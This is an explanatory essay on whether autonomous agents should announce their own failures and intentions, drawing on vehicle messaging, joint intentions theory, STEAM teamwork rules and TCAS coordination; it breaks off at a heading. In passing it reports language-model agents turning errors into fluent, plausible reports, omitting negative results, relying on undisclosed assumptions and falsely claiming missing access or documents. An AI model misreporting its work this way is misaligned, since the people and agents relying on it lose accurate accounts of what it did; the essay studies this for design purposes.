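# Should AI agents broadcast their own imminent failures and intentions to other agents?

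## What agents can tell each other about failures and plans

Autonomous systems that share a road, an airspace or a computer network get in each other's way, and many can send messages about their condition and next moves. A car can transmit that it has broken down, an airliner's collision-avoidance unit can transmit its planned direction for passing another aircraft, and a program can report that it has stopped a task before finishing it. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much of this information these systems should send, to whom and how early.

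Suppose a driverless car loses power on a country road and stops just beyond a blind bend. The next car arrives at 80 kilometres an hour. If it takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 75 metres to stop, but the bend may give it a clear view of only 50. A radio message can warn it from beyond the bend, where better cameras would not help, and each second of notice gives it another 22 metres. European cars already have a standard message for this purpose, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM). The road operator also needs to know, since it may want to close the lane, as does the company that runs the car, which has to send a tow truck. The stopped car's computer may have registered a falling voltage half a minute before the wheels stopped, when a warning would have been most useful but also most likely to turn out unnecessary.

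### Agents and their messages

An agent is a system that perceives, decides and acts with some autonomy. Examples include the stranded car, a drone, and the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that airliners carry. The newest kind is a program driven by a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes such an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop: the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Under this definition, a language model that answers a single question is not an agent because it has no such loop. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run a loop, but only for one narrow job.

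Reid and colleagues caution that when they say an agent "plans", they mean it produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person. The same caution applies to an announced intention, because a language-model agent's statement of its plan and its later action are separate outputs that can differ.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as several agents that communicate and coordinate towards a common goal. The agents may work as equals or under a lead agent. Traffic fits this definition only loosely, since the cars at the bend share little besides the road.

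An agent can send a failure signal, which reports that it has failed, is failing or expects to fail, or an intention signal, which reports what it is about to do. One event can produce both, as when the car transmits that it is losing power and that it will pull onto the verge. Receivers of a failure signal have reason to stop relying on the sender for something, while those who plan around an intention signal are relying on the sender to make a move it could still change. Neither idea is new in software. Sander and colleagues trace agent languages back to the early 1990s, and one of them, FIPA ACL, already let programs express intentions, requests and proposals in messages with fixed fields for sender, receiver and content.

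The stranded car does not know who is coming, so it has to broadcast its warning, sending it to every agent in reach, including cars that are driving away and must discard it. An addressed message suits a sender that knows who depends on it, such as a program working on a task for another program. Habiba and Khan (2025) write in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* that communication in today's main software protocols is typically one-to-one. They propose adding "gossip", in which each agent passes news to a few randomly chosen peers, who pass it on in turn. In their illustration, an item that starts with one agent reaches all four members of a group in two rounds. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, and they concede that gossiped news can go stale and that false items spread in the same way as true ones.

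An agent can also report to a coordinator, which is a service, lead agent or person that collects reports and decides who must give way or stop. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated cars on conflicting paths at a crossing without traffic lights. If a safety system takes over each car separately, it can prevent the collision but leave each car waiting for the other, even though each decision was reasonable by itself. Either a fixed priority rule or a coordinator with a view of the whole scene then has to determine which car goes first.

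### Before, during and after a failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the car, a corroded cable would be the fault, the falling voltage the error, and the loss of drive the failure.

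A signal can refer to a failure that has happened (the car has stopped), one that is under way (the car can still move, but no faster than 30 kilometres an hour) or one that the agent only predicts (the voltage is dropping, but everything still works). Other agents can, at least in principle, check the first two by looking at the car, but they cannot check the third this way because the voltage isn't visible.

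Predictions are also hard to judge because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, many errors never become failures. A backup may take over, the system may never use the damaged part of its state, or correct data may overwrite it. A car may read its sensors correctly, send a warning and still drive home without trouble. Avižienis and colleagues define a false alarm as a signal of lost function when no failure has occurred. That definition works for reports about the present but not for forecasts, which come before any failure. A forecast needs a probability and a time limit, and one case is not enough to judge it. If an agent sends "70 per cent likely to stop within a minute" a hundred times, it should stop within a minute about seventy times. This match between stated likelihood and actual frequency is called calibration.

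### Stopping, signalling and carrying on

When an agent fails, other agents may see it stop, signal that it is failing, or keep running and send wrong output.

Over a network, an agent that has stopped looks the same as one with a slow connection, so the others have to guess how long to wait. *Design and performance analysis of fail-signal based consensus protocols for Byzantine faults* (Tariq, 2007) addresses this problem with a "fail-signal" process, made of redundant processes that continually check each other's performance. It fails only by crashing, and it signals its imminent failure so that the other machines don't have to guess. When no failures occurred, the protocol that Tariq studied most closely outperformed a widely admired older one. The drawback is that the system has to run extra processes so that they can check one another.

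That design shows that any failure signal depends on a detector. Avižienis and colleagues note that detectors can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. When the detector misses a failure, the agent carries on.

This third case may be the most common one for language-model agents. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what engineers call gray failures, in which an agent stays available and returns correctly formed replies but has become worse at solving some tasks. The decline has to last, since healthy agents also make mistakes. Stale memory, a broken tool or an overflowing context (the text that the model works from) can cause it. A heartbeat, the periodic message that shows a program is still running, does not reveal the problem because the agent keeps sending it.

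Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a worse kind of failure, called "fail-plausible", in which the language model turns an error into a fluent, believable report to the user. In the system Wu followed, people looking at the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures, while the automated tests and health checks kept passing during most incidents. This evidence comes from one researcher studying one system. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite covering twelve multi-agent systems, about 75 per cent of the recorded failures were also silent, meaning the answers looked plausible but were wrong or too thin to use. Exceptions and timeouts, which ordinary software detects by itself, made up only about 8 per cent, and most of the rest were empty answers. The models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025, so I would not assume the same percentages for current agents.

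Some failures do not fit neatly into any set of three categories. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) sorts the symptoms in bug reports about language-model agents into crashes, hangs, retry loops, errors in the output and silent errors. An agent in a retry loop is still running and may not have sent anything false, but it delivers nothing.

Wrong output can also be deliberate. Engineers call agents that send unreliable information Byzantine. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides them into faulty agents, which follow the rules but make mistakes, and adversarial ones, and assumes that their peers cannot tell the two apart. Failure signals help little against either kind, because adversarial agents have every reason not to send them and faulty agents often haven't detected their mistakes.

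### From sharing status to taking orders

Messages also differ in how much they require of the receiver. The most useful scale comes from road traffic. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines four classes of cooperation in J3216, which it first issued in 2020. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). The slogans and most of the road examples in the table below come from a 2022 brief by the US Federal Highway Administration, *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases*. J3216 covers only road traffic, and the last two columns extend it by analogy.

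| Class | Slogan | On the road | In the air | Between programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | "Here I am and what I see" | Brake lights | An aircraft transmits its position | An agent reports that its task has failed |
| B, intent-sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | Turn signal | A pilot announces a turn by radio | An agent reports that it is about to edit a file |
| C, agreement-seeking | "Let's do this together" | Hand signals between drivers at a merge | Two TCAS units settle on opposite directions | Two agents settle which of them edits the file |
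| D, prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | An official assigns a lane | A controller orders a climb | A lead agent orders another to stop |

The breakdown warning at the bend belongs in class A, and the announcement that the car will pull onto the verge belongs in class B. A predicted failure doesn't clearly fit either class, because it concerns the future, like an intention, but isn't planned. It is probably best to treat it as a status report that includes a forecast.

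Sharing status creates few obligations. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) is an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the 2021 edition of J3216. Under its definition, even a pedestrian with a suitable device can take part, and receivers may use or ignore the information. Sharing intent gives receivers more information to act on. In an example from *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023), a lead car broadcasts that it will turn left at an intersection, and the car behind adjusts its speed and path.

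According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), cooperation becomes agreement-seeking when a sender proposes what another party should do, and the parties need both the ability and the authority to agree. FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) reports a small example from a closed track in Florida, where a car in the merging lane asked the leader of a platoon for permission to join and the leader accepted. Under the glossary's definition, a vehicle may depart from the plan even after agreeing to it, and every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do.

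Directives rely on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey, whether or not it is willing. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) says that transport authorities and fleet operations centres may issue them. In a system built by Wang and colleagues, cars continually upload their state and planned path to a roadside unit, which assesses the next three seconds and sends a replacement path only to the cars it finds unsafe. On a driving benchmark, this cut safety violations by 88 per cent on average, though the design relies on the unit perceiving the scene accurately and the cars following its instructions closely.

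The boundaries between classes are not sharp. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) describes a car that announces that it intends to change lanes and then sees another car's published path shift. The first car may infer that the other is making room. The two have then more or less reached an agreement, although they have only shared plans.

The higher classes also need better radio performance. Zhan et al. (2026), in *Characterizing the Impact of C-V2X PC5 Radio on Cooperative Driving Automation*, sent agreement-seeking messages for three simulated cars through two real radios. These radios cannot send and receive at once, so synchronised sending lost more messages and the cars spent less time cooperating. Sending more often increased that time, even though a larger share of messages was lost. A breakdown warning can tolerate more loss, because only one of its many copies has to arrive.

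SAE says J3216 does not imply that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe. People who accept the whole scale still disagree about how much of it agents should use. Some think agents have a duty to warn each other when they are about to fail or act. Others want agents to report to a coordinator, which then decides. A third group wants agents to say little and let other agents observe what they do. The main points of disagreement are whether agents can foresee their own failures, whether receivers use warnings well, whether agents keep to the intentions they announce, how easily an attacker can forge a signal, and who is liable when a signal goes wrong.

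## The view that agents owe their teammates a warning

The case for a duty to warn comes from research on teams. Around 1990, the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked what distinguishes a team of agents from individuals whose actions happen to fit together. Under their theory of joint intentions, a member who privately concludes that the team's goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must make this known to the others.

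*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with an example of two drivers. A leads the way to B's home, and B follows until it recognises the route. Each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the plan, but nothing in the arrangement stops it from speeding off without signalling to B. Likewise, once B knows the way, it can pull over to enjoy the scenery without signalling to A.

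The arrangement can break down even if neither driver discovers anything. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop. Because either driver could leave silently, every turn or stop becomes ambiguous.

### How a private belief becomes a duty to tell

Levesque and colleagues first define a persistent goal for a single agent. The agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true or never will be. It may also drop p if its reason for pursuing it, q, no longer holds.

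Replacing belief with mutual belief throughout is not enough to extend this to two agents, because one of them can learn something privately. (Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.) With that change, the pair would keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was finished. But if A alone finds out that p is impossible, A must drop p, so the pair no longer shares the goal, although no mutual belief has ended it. Letting the commitment lapse as soon as the members are unsure of each other would not work either, because any doubt would then dissolve the convoy.

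The solution is to require less of each member. A member holds p as a "weak goal" if one of the following is true:

- It believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true.
- It believes that p is true and wants the team to mutually believe this.
- It believes that p can never be true and wants the team to mutually believe this.
- It believes that q no longer holds and wants the team to mutually believe this.

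The 1990 paper has only the first three cases. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) includes the fourth.

Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it to be true. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has p as at least a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p has been achieved, is impossible or is irrelevant.

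Suppose again that A concludes that it can't find B's house. The two do not yet mutually believe this, so A must still hold p as a weak goal. A can't still want to reach the house, because it thinks that is impossible, and it doesn't think that they have arrived or that B no longer wants to go home. The only case left is that A wants both of them to believe that the goal is impossible, and A has to keep wanting this until they do. A's commitment to reach the house has become a commitment to tell B. The proof assumes that A will not change its mind and can always communicate with B.

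This duty follows from the definition of a joint persistent goal, not from a moral claim. An agent that would leave silently never had such a goal, so anyone who wants to deny the duty can deny that the agents are a team. The duty concerns what the team believes, and a message is only the usual way to change that. If both drivers can see that a bridge is out, neither needs to tell the other.

In return for owing warnings, an agent can keep working without constantly checking on its partners, because it can count on them to tell it if the work becomes pointless. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) say that in exchange for the overhead of acting together, the agent can share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

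Software agents can take on the duty by exchanging two messages. In Smith and Cohen's account, an agent takes on its side of the duty as soon as it requests a task, so it must tell the receiver if it no longer needs the work. The receiver can refuse the request, and takes on its side only when it confirms. An agent that finishes the job without telling anyone still has an obligation, because the team doesn't yet mutually believe the job is done.

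### STEAM and the price of a message

The theory leaves out the effort of reaching mutual belief. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) addresses this with STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork, which he tested mainly on simulated helicopter pilots in a military training system. The pilots' earlier, hand-written coordination plans had failed in odd ways. In one run, a commander finished an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

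STEAM prevents the commander's mistake by not letting a pilot end a shared step without updating the team. The crashed scout is a harder case because it can't send a message, so the other pilots have to notice the loss themselves, work out that the step cannot succeed without a scout, and fly home. Agents with a duty to warn therefore also need to watch one another, in case a failure comes too suddenly to report.

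When an agent learns that a shared step has ended, STEAM has it send a message only if

**τ × Cmt > Cc**

- τ (tau) is the probability that teammates do not already know.
- Cmt is the cost to the team if some members stop while others carry on.
- Cc is the cost of sending the message, including any risk that an enemy overhears it.

Sending the message always costs the team Cc. Silence costs the team Cmt only if the teammates don't already know, which has probability τ, so its expected cost is τ × Cmt.

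To try the rule with invented numbers, suppose each message takes 1 minute of the team's time. A scout behind a hill finds that its camera has died, so it cannot survey the battle position. There is a 0.9 chance that the waiting helicopters don't know, and if so they will waste 20 minutes. Silence would waste 0.9 × 20 = 18 minutes on average, so the scout should speak. Later it passes a landmark in clear weather with the others alongside. There is a 0.05 chance that they missed it, and the mix-up would waste 4 minutes. Silence would now waste only 0.2 minutes on average, so the scout should say nothing. When the stakes are high, even a small chance that teammates don't know can justify a message, and Tambe's pilots reported enemy tanks that their teammates had probably seen.

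So far the scout has been certain. If its camera is only flickering, the rule needs two more symbols: δ (delta), the probability that the event really does end the step, and Cn, the nuisance cost of calling a halt for nothing. The agent should then call a halt only if

**δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn**

With δ at 0.3 and Cn at 10 minutes, the left side is 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 and the right side is 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, so the scout shouldn't call off the survey. For such cases, Tambe adds a milder message that reports a threat to the shared step without ending it. This message has no nuisance cost but brings less benefit. If the benefit is 2 minutes smaller, sending the message loses at most 3 minutes in total, compared with an expected loss of 5.4 minutes from silence. STEAM's agents send it, for instance, when they fail in their own role. In this line of work, it is the closest message to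 a signal of imminent failure.

STEAM was less exact than its formulas suggest. It used only the values low, medium and high, took its costs from domain knowledge, and estimated τ by assuming that pilots flying together see the same things. It still greatly reduced communication. A "cautious" team that reported everything sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the selective STEAM team for the same job, and with more than six helicopters its attack simulation could no longer run in real time. A "reckless" team, which communicated only when a misunderstanding would be very harmful, got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions. In a different mission, one or two messages were enough until Tambe made some of the helicopters arrive late.

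### How far the rules fall short of the best policy

These trials showed that STEAM worked, but not how much better a team could do. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) built a model called COM-MTDP to measure this. It describes a team task by its possible states, the agents' actions and messages, what each agent can observe, the probability of each action's effects, and a reward that the whole team shares. A program can then calculate the expected reward of any rule for sending messages.

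Their test case has two helicopters, an escort and a transport, crossing enemy territory with a radar at one of eight possible positions on the route. Only the escort can destroy the radar, so the transport flies close to the ground at half speed until it learns that the radar is gone. After destroying the radar, the escort must decide whether to tell the transport.

Pynadath and Tambe varied two quantities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 versions of the task. The quantities were the penalty for sending the message and observability, which affects how likely the transport is to see the radar's destruction for itself. The transport never sees it when observability is 0 and always sees it when observability is 1. At values in between, the chance falls with distance, and is about 18 per cent at an observability of 0.5 from two steps away.

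They compared four rules with a "locally optimal" policy, which calculates whether telling teammates at that moment is better than never telling them. The "always tell" rule follows the interpretation of joint intentions that Nick Jennings used in a 1995 system for managing an electricity network. The losses are measured in the same units as the penalty for sending a message.

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
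|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling did worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport would probably have seen the event anyway, and silence did worst under the opposite conditions. The two policies nearly tied partly because the averages treat all 121 versions as equally likely. Pynadath and Tambe prove that telling everything is the best policy when messages carry no penalty. They also show that removing the penalty makes good plans much easier to compute for a team whose members each see only part of the situation.

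STEAM lost less because it switched between sending the message and staying silent as conditions changed. But within any one version of the task, it either always sent the message or never did, while the better policy also depended on how far the transport still had to fly. Early in the trip, even a message with a high penalty was worth sending. An exhaustive search found a further refinement for conditions of high observability, in which the escort waits one step and sends the message only if it sees the transport still flying slowly. This improved the average result by only 0.011, and the search took more than 150 minutes, compared with under 5 seconds for the local calculation.

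The experiment is indirect evidence about failure signals, because the escort only ever reports a success. Pynadath and Tambe say that their method extends to goals that have become impossible, but they did not test that. A transport that never gets the "all clear" stays low and arrives late but safe, whereas teammates who never get a failure warning go on relying on something that no longer works. The table may therefore understate the harm from not reporting a failure.

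### What the argument assumes

The theory needs agents to be sincere, so Smith and Cohen assume that when one agent wants another to believe something, it wants the other to hold a true belief. This assumption rules out lying but not honest error. The duty to warn also has a limit that matters for language-model agents, which don't notice many of their own failures. An agent that doesn't know it has failed has no private belief to share, so under this theory it violates no duty by carrying on.

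The theory also treats belief as all or nothing. The duty to warn begins when A believes that the goal is impossible, so a 70 per cent chance of breaking down within a minute does not trigger it. STEAM's δ fills this gap in principle, if the agent can estimate its own chance of failing. Whether it can is a separate empirical question.

Mutual belief is a demanding standard. If radio messages can get lost, A needs an acknowledgement from B, B needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) leaves mutual belief out of its basic definitions because no system with an unreliable channel can achieve it. But Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show that a weaker variant of common belief is enough for agents to act jointly. In practice, STEAM's team leader repeats a request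 if no reply arrives in time, although Tambe left the general problem of unreliable channels for later work.

### Whether language-model agents behave this way

Today's agents report to teammates without being programmed with weak goals, but they do so unevenly. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on 240 team tasks and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported a teammate's misconduct in every test. In another set of tasks, a model took over from a weaker one that had cheated or left a false record. To pass, it had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims. The flagship models passed between 64 and 98 per cent of these tasks. A model could fail by missing any of the four requirements, so the scores don't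 measure how often models told the team.

Acting without a prompt was harder. When the team needed something that was nobody's job, the flagship models passed 73 per cent of tests, and models with downloadable weights passed 16 per cent. None of the benchmark's eight categories covers an agent that has to announce that it is about to fail.

The joint intentions duty applies most directly to an agent that discovers an approach is hopeless, but the evidence on this case is less encouraging. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) studied agents that searched for an answer together and could choose what to report. The agents often left out results, especially negative ones that would have let teammates rule out a wrong hypothesis. The models named in the paper include small ones such as GPT-5.4-Nano, so stronger models may do better.

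Talking has a drawback for these agents too, mostly the time it takes. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, pairs with a chat channel played against silent teams of the same models. Trying to agree slowed the talkers down and locked them into an expensive plan. Without that plan, the channel became useful, and teammates coordinated their targets for 30 per cent of their kills, compared with 4 per cent for the silent team. A short factual warning should take less time than a negotiation, which favours failure signals over long discussions of intentions.

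### Agents with different owners

In STEAM, an agent weighs losses to the whole team, and this approach fails when agents work for different people. In the example of the scout with the dead camera, silence would lose the team 18 minutes, while a message would take 1. If the scout belongs to one company and the waiting helicopters to another, a scout that counts only its own company's minutes will stay silent. The rule leads to the right choice again only if something, such as a contract with a penalty, makes the sender bear part of the loss.

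*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent served a different person or organisation and kept its own files and instructions. Whether an agent contacted its peers depended mostly on whether the wording of its task pointed it to them. When asked to analyse a file they didn't have, some agents said so, while others relied on assumptions without disclosing it. Some lead agents reported documents as "not provided" when they had never asked the peers who held them. Many of these scenarios were cooperative, so conflicting interests can't explain all of the failures to communicate.

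Failure signals can also be mistaken. In one run, an agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched the pages with a script. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that other agents accept such reports and stop trying, and no agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. A duty to warn is therefore of limited use between agents with different owners without some way to check the warning.

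An agent that confirms a request from another owner's agent still has part of this duty, because the two then have a joint goal in Smith and Cohen's sense, limited to that task. For example, a carrier's agent that has agreed to deliver a part should tell the buyer if it can't, even though it owes the buyer nothing else and may keep its other business confidential.

This duty is hard to enforce because the buyer can't inspect what the carrier's agent believes. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) recounts an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who argued that if the meaning of a message depends on private mental states, no third party can test whether an agent complied. He proposed basing meaning on public commitments instead. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains such a commitment as an obligation that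 one agent owes another and that an observer who sees the messages can verify. For example, the carrier's agent might promise to report by 3 p.m. if the part has not left the depot. A depot scan and a message log would show whether it kept this promise, but not whether it had suspected a delay since noon. A public commitment therefore secures early warnings only if the parties also name an early, observable trigger, such as a missed scan.

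Joint intentions theory supports no duty to warn unless there is a request or a contract. Levesque and colleagues use ordinary traffic as their example of coordination without teamwork. Under their theory, the driverless car stranded beyond the bend has no duty to warn the cars behind it, so any such duty has to come from traffic law, technical standards or a general obligation not to endanger strangers.

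## How aircraft announce their avoidance manoeuvres to each other

Two airliners on crossing paths usually belong to different companies and have no joint goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense, but a technical standard requires them to announce their avoidance manoeuvres to each other. International rules have required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system since the early 2000s. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, reports that at least 25,000 aircraft have TCAS, one such system. TCAS is the strongest working example of intention signals because engineers have defined its messages exactly and can check from radar recordings how crews respond.

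TCAS is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It does not use the controller's instructions, the flight plan or the pilot's intentions, so that it stays independent of whatever went wrong. It issues traffic advisories, which prompt the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and resolution advisories (RAs), which instruct them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

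### From a radio reply to an advisory

Every airliner has a transponder, a radio that answers queries from radars and other aircraft. The modern type, called Mode S, also transmits the aircraft's 24-bit address once a second. A TCAS unit that picks up an address queries that aircraft. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. Repeating the query about once a second also gives the closing speed.

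TCAS bases its alerts on the time left until closest approach, which it estimates by dividing distance by closing speed, assuming that the aircraft are on a collision course. It uses time because a fast jet ten miles away leaves the pilots less time to react than a slow propeller aircraft at the same distance. The alert thresholds rise with altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, they are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory (RA).

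Suppose two airliners fly towards each other at 35,000 feet with a closing speed of 900 knots, which is 0.25 nautical miles per second. In 35 seconds they cover 8.75 nautical miles. The actual test is slightly more cautious, so that it also catches aircraft that drift together too slowly for the time alone to raise an alarm:

**(r − D²/r) / v ≤ 35 seconds**

- r is the distance between the aircraft.
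- v is the closing speed.
- D is a safety distance, set at 1.1 nautical miles for this altitude.

If v is 0.25, the aircraft reach the threshold when r is about 8.9 nautical miles (16.5 kilometres). The traffic advisory, which uses a larger safety distance, would have come at about 12.1 nautical miles.

The unit then checks altitude. Two aircraft at this height meet the condition for a threat if they are within 700 feet vertically or will reach the same altitude within the time limit. The airliners in the example are at the same altitude, so each unit classes the other aircraft as a threat.

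To choose a direction, the unit projects its own aircraft climbing and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, after allowing the pilot 5 seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical distance from the other aircraft, then the mildest manoeuvre that still achieves a set minimum, 600 feet at this altitude. TCAS doesn't order turns because it can't measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough.

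In the example, a pilot who responds as the calculation assumes will climb about 700 feet before the closest approach. The two aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends, but they are still at the same altitude when they meet if both climb equally.

### Settling who goes above

A unit that issues an RA against another TCAS aircraft also sends that aircraft a message restricting its choice of manoeuvre. If the sender has chosen to climb, the message means "do not pass above". The unit repeats the message at least once a second for as long as the RA lasts. The message is addressed only to that aircraft, but the unit also broadcasts its RA to receivers on the ground, and some countries now show RAs to controllers.

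Before choosing a direction, each unit checks for a message from the other. The two units usually detect the threat at slightly different moments, so the first chooses freely and the second takes the opposite direction. If the eastbound airliner's unit chooses "climb" first, the westbound unit receives "do not pass above" and chooses "descend".

Occasionally both units detect the threat at once, and both may choose "climb". The aircraft with the higher Mode S address must then reverse. For example, if the eastbound aircraft's address is 1200 and the westbound one's is 3400 (shortened here), the westbound crew hears "Climb, climb" and then, about a second later, "Descend, descend NOW". The eastbound crew keeps its original instruction. The rule ignores which aircraft is better placed to climb, but both units can apply it without negotiating.

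Engineers call this exchange coordination. EUROCONTROL says the word may mislead because it suggests negotiation, while the exchange is "merely a straightforward announcement of intent". Neither aircraft proposes or accepts a plan, and the receiving unit doesn't send an acknowledgement. On SAE's scale, the result looks like agreement-seeking, but the method is closer to intent-sharing, with a prescriptive rule for ties.

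### Why such a small vocabulary works

The two units only have to settle which aircraft passes above the other. This fixes both aircraft's directions, so the receiver doesn't need to know anything else about the sender's plan. Each unit can still choose the strength of its own manoeuvre. If the westbound aircraft needs only to level off, its unit can order that, whatever rate of climb the eastbound unit has chosen.

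The aircraft repeat their messages instead of exchanging the endless acknowledgements that mutual belief would require. If one message is lost, the next follows within a second and makes sense without it. Four manufacturers make the equipment, but all of it runs the same avoidance and coordination algorithms, so the equipment on both aircraft interprets messages and breaks ties by the same rules. The two crews also want the same outcome, so neither gains by misreporting its direction, although someone outside the encounter might want to forge a message.

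These conditions are unusual, since a program that announces a change to a shared file has far more than two options, and its peers may run different software. Even in the air, when an aircraft faces several threats, its unit coordinates with each TCAS aircraft separately and looks for a manoeuvre that suits them all, which may leave less than the usual spacing. Such encounters account for less than 1 per cent of RAs.

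The vocabulary also has no warning for the most dangerous equipment failure, the loss of the transponder. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet flew towards each other at the same altitude over Brazil. The Legacy's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, which made the jet invisible to the Boeing's TCAS and put its own TCAS into standby. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. As with Tambe's crashed scout, the failure had disabled the means of reporting it. The newer ACAS Xa system alerts the crew if the transponder unexpectedly drops out, so that they can report the failure by radio.

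### How much risk TCAS removes

Collisions are too rare to measure the benefit directly, so engineers simulate large numbers of close encounters. They express the result as a risk ratio, the risk with the system divided by the risk without it. EUROCONTROL gives a ratio of 4.9 per cent for the current version of TCAS, so it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 20. This figure covers only the avoidance logic and leaves out problems such as poor tracking. A EUROCONTROL safety letter from November 2002 gave a factor of 25 for encounters in which both aircraft have the system and both pilots follow their RAs.

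The benefit depends heavily on that last condition. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, simulated TCAS version 7.0 with two models of air traffic. One represented European airspace, and the other was a standard from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, designed as a harder test for some parts of the logic. The table shows the resulting risk ratios, where lower is safer.

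| Situation | European model | ICAO model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow their RAs | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot does not follow | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.7% | 9.9% |

In both models, meeting an aircraft without TCAS was safer than meeting one whose pilot ignored its TCAS. An aircraft without TCAS doesn't announce a direction, so the other aircraft's TCAS can choose whichever direction looks best and change it later. When TCAS tells a pilot to climb, it also transmits "do not pass above", and the other aircraft's TCAS plans around that message even if the pilot never climbs. An announcement that the sender doesn't carry out can therefore do more harm than no announcement.

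### How often the alerts are needed

EUROCONTROL reports on a year of radar recordings made in the late 2010s in the busiest part of European airspace. About 9 million flight hours produced 1,242 initial RAs, or roughly three and a half a day. These came from 1,072 encounters, and both aircraft received an RA in only 170 of them, so the announcements are a safeguard for a minority of already rare encounters. In the others, the second aircraft had no RA whose direction the message could influence, often because the first had already begun to move away.

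In over two-thirds of European RAs, the aircraft still had the separation that air traffic control requires. These RAs were not necessarily false alarms. The two airliners in the example are on a collision course while 8.9 nautical miles apart, which is more than the 5 that controllers commonly require at cruising altitude.

Many RAs are still unnecessary, usually because TCAS has no information about the pilot's intention to level off at a selected altitude. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another one. TCAS projects the climb as continuing. When the aircraft is 1,750 feet below the other, the projection has them at the same altitude in 35 seconds. If they are also close enough horizontally, the crew gets an RA 750 feet below the altitude where the aircraft was going to level off anyway.

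At 1,500 feet per minute, the same aircraft would reach its planned altitude 40 seconds before the projected meeting, which is too early to trigger an RA. ICAO therefore recommends slowing to that rate for the last 1,000 feet when traffic is nearby. In the radar recordings, 64 per cent of initial RAs were instructions to level off, and most of these aircraft had been climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute.

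Sharing the selected altitude might prevent some of these alerts. But it would make TCAS depend on a setting that could be wrong or that the pilot might overshoot, and the designers preferred an independent system. On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot instead slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory if the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude, so its movement shows its intention without an additional message.

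### How often pilots comply

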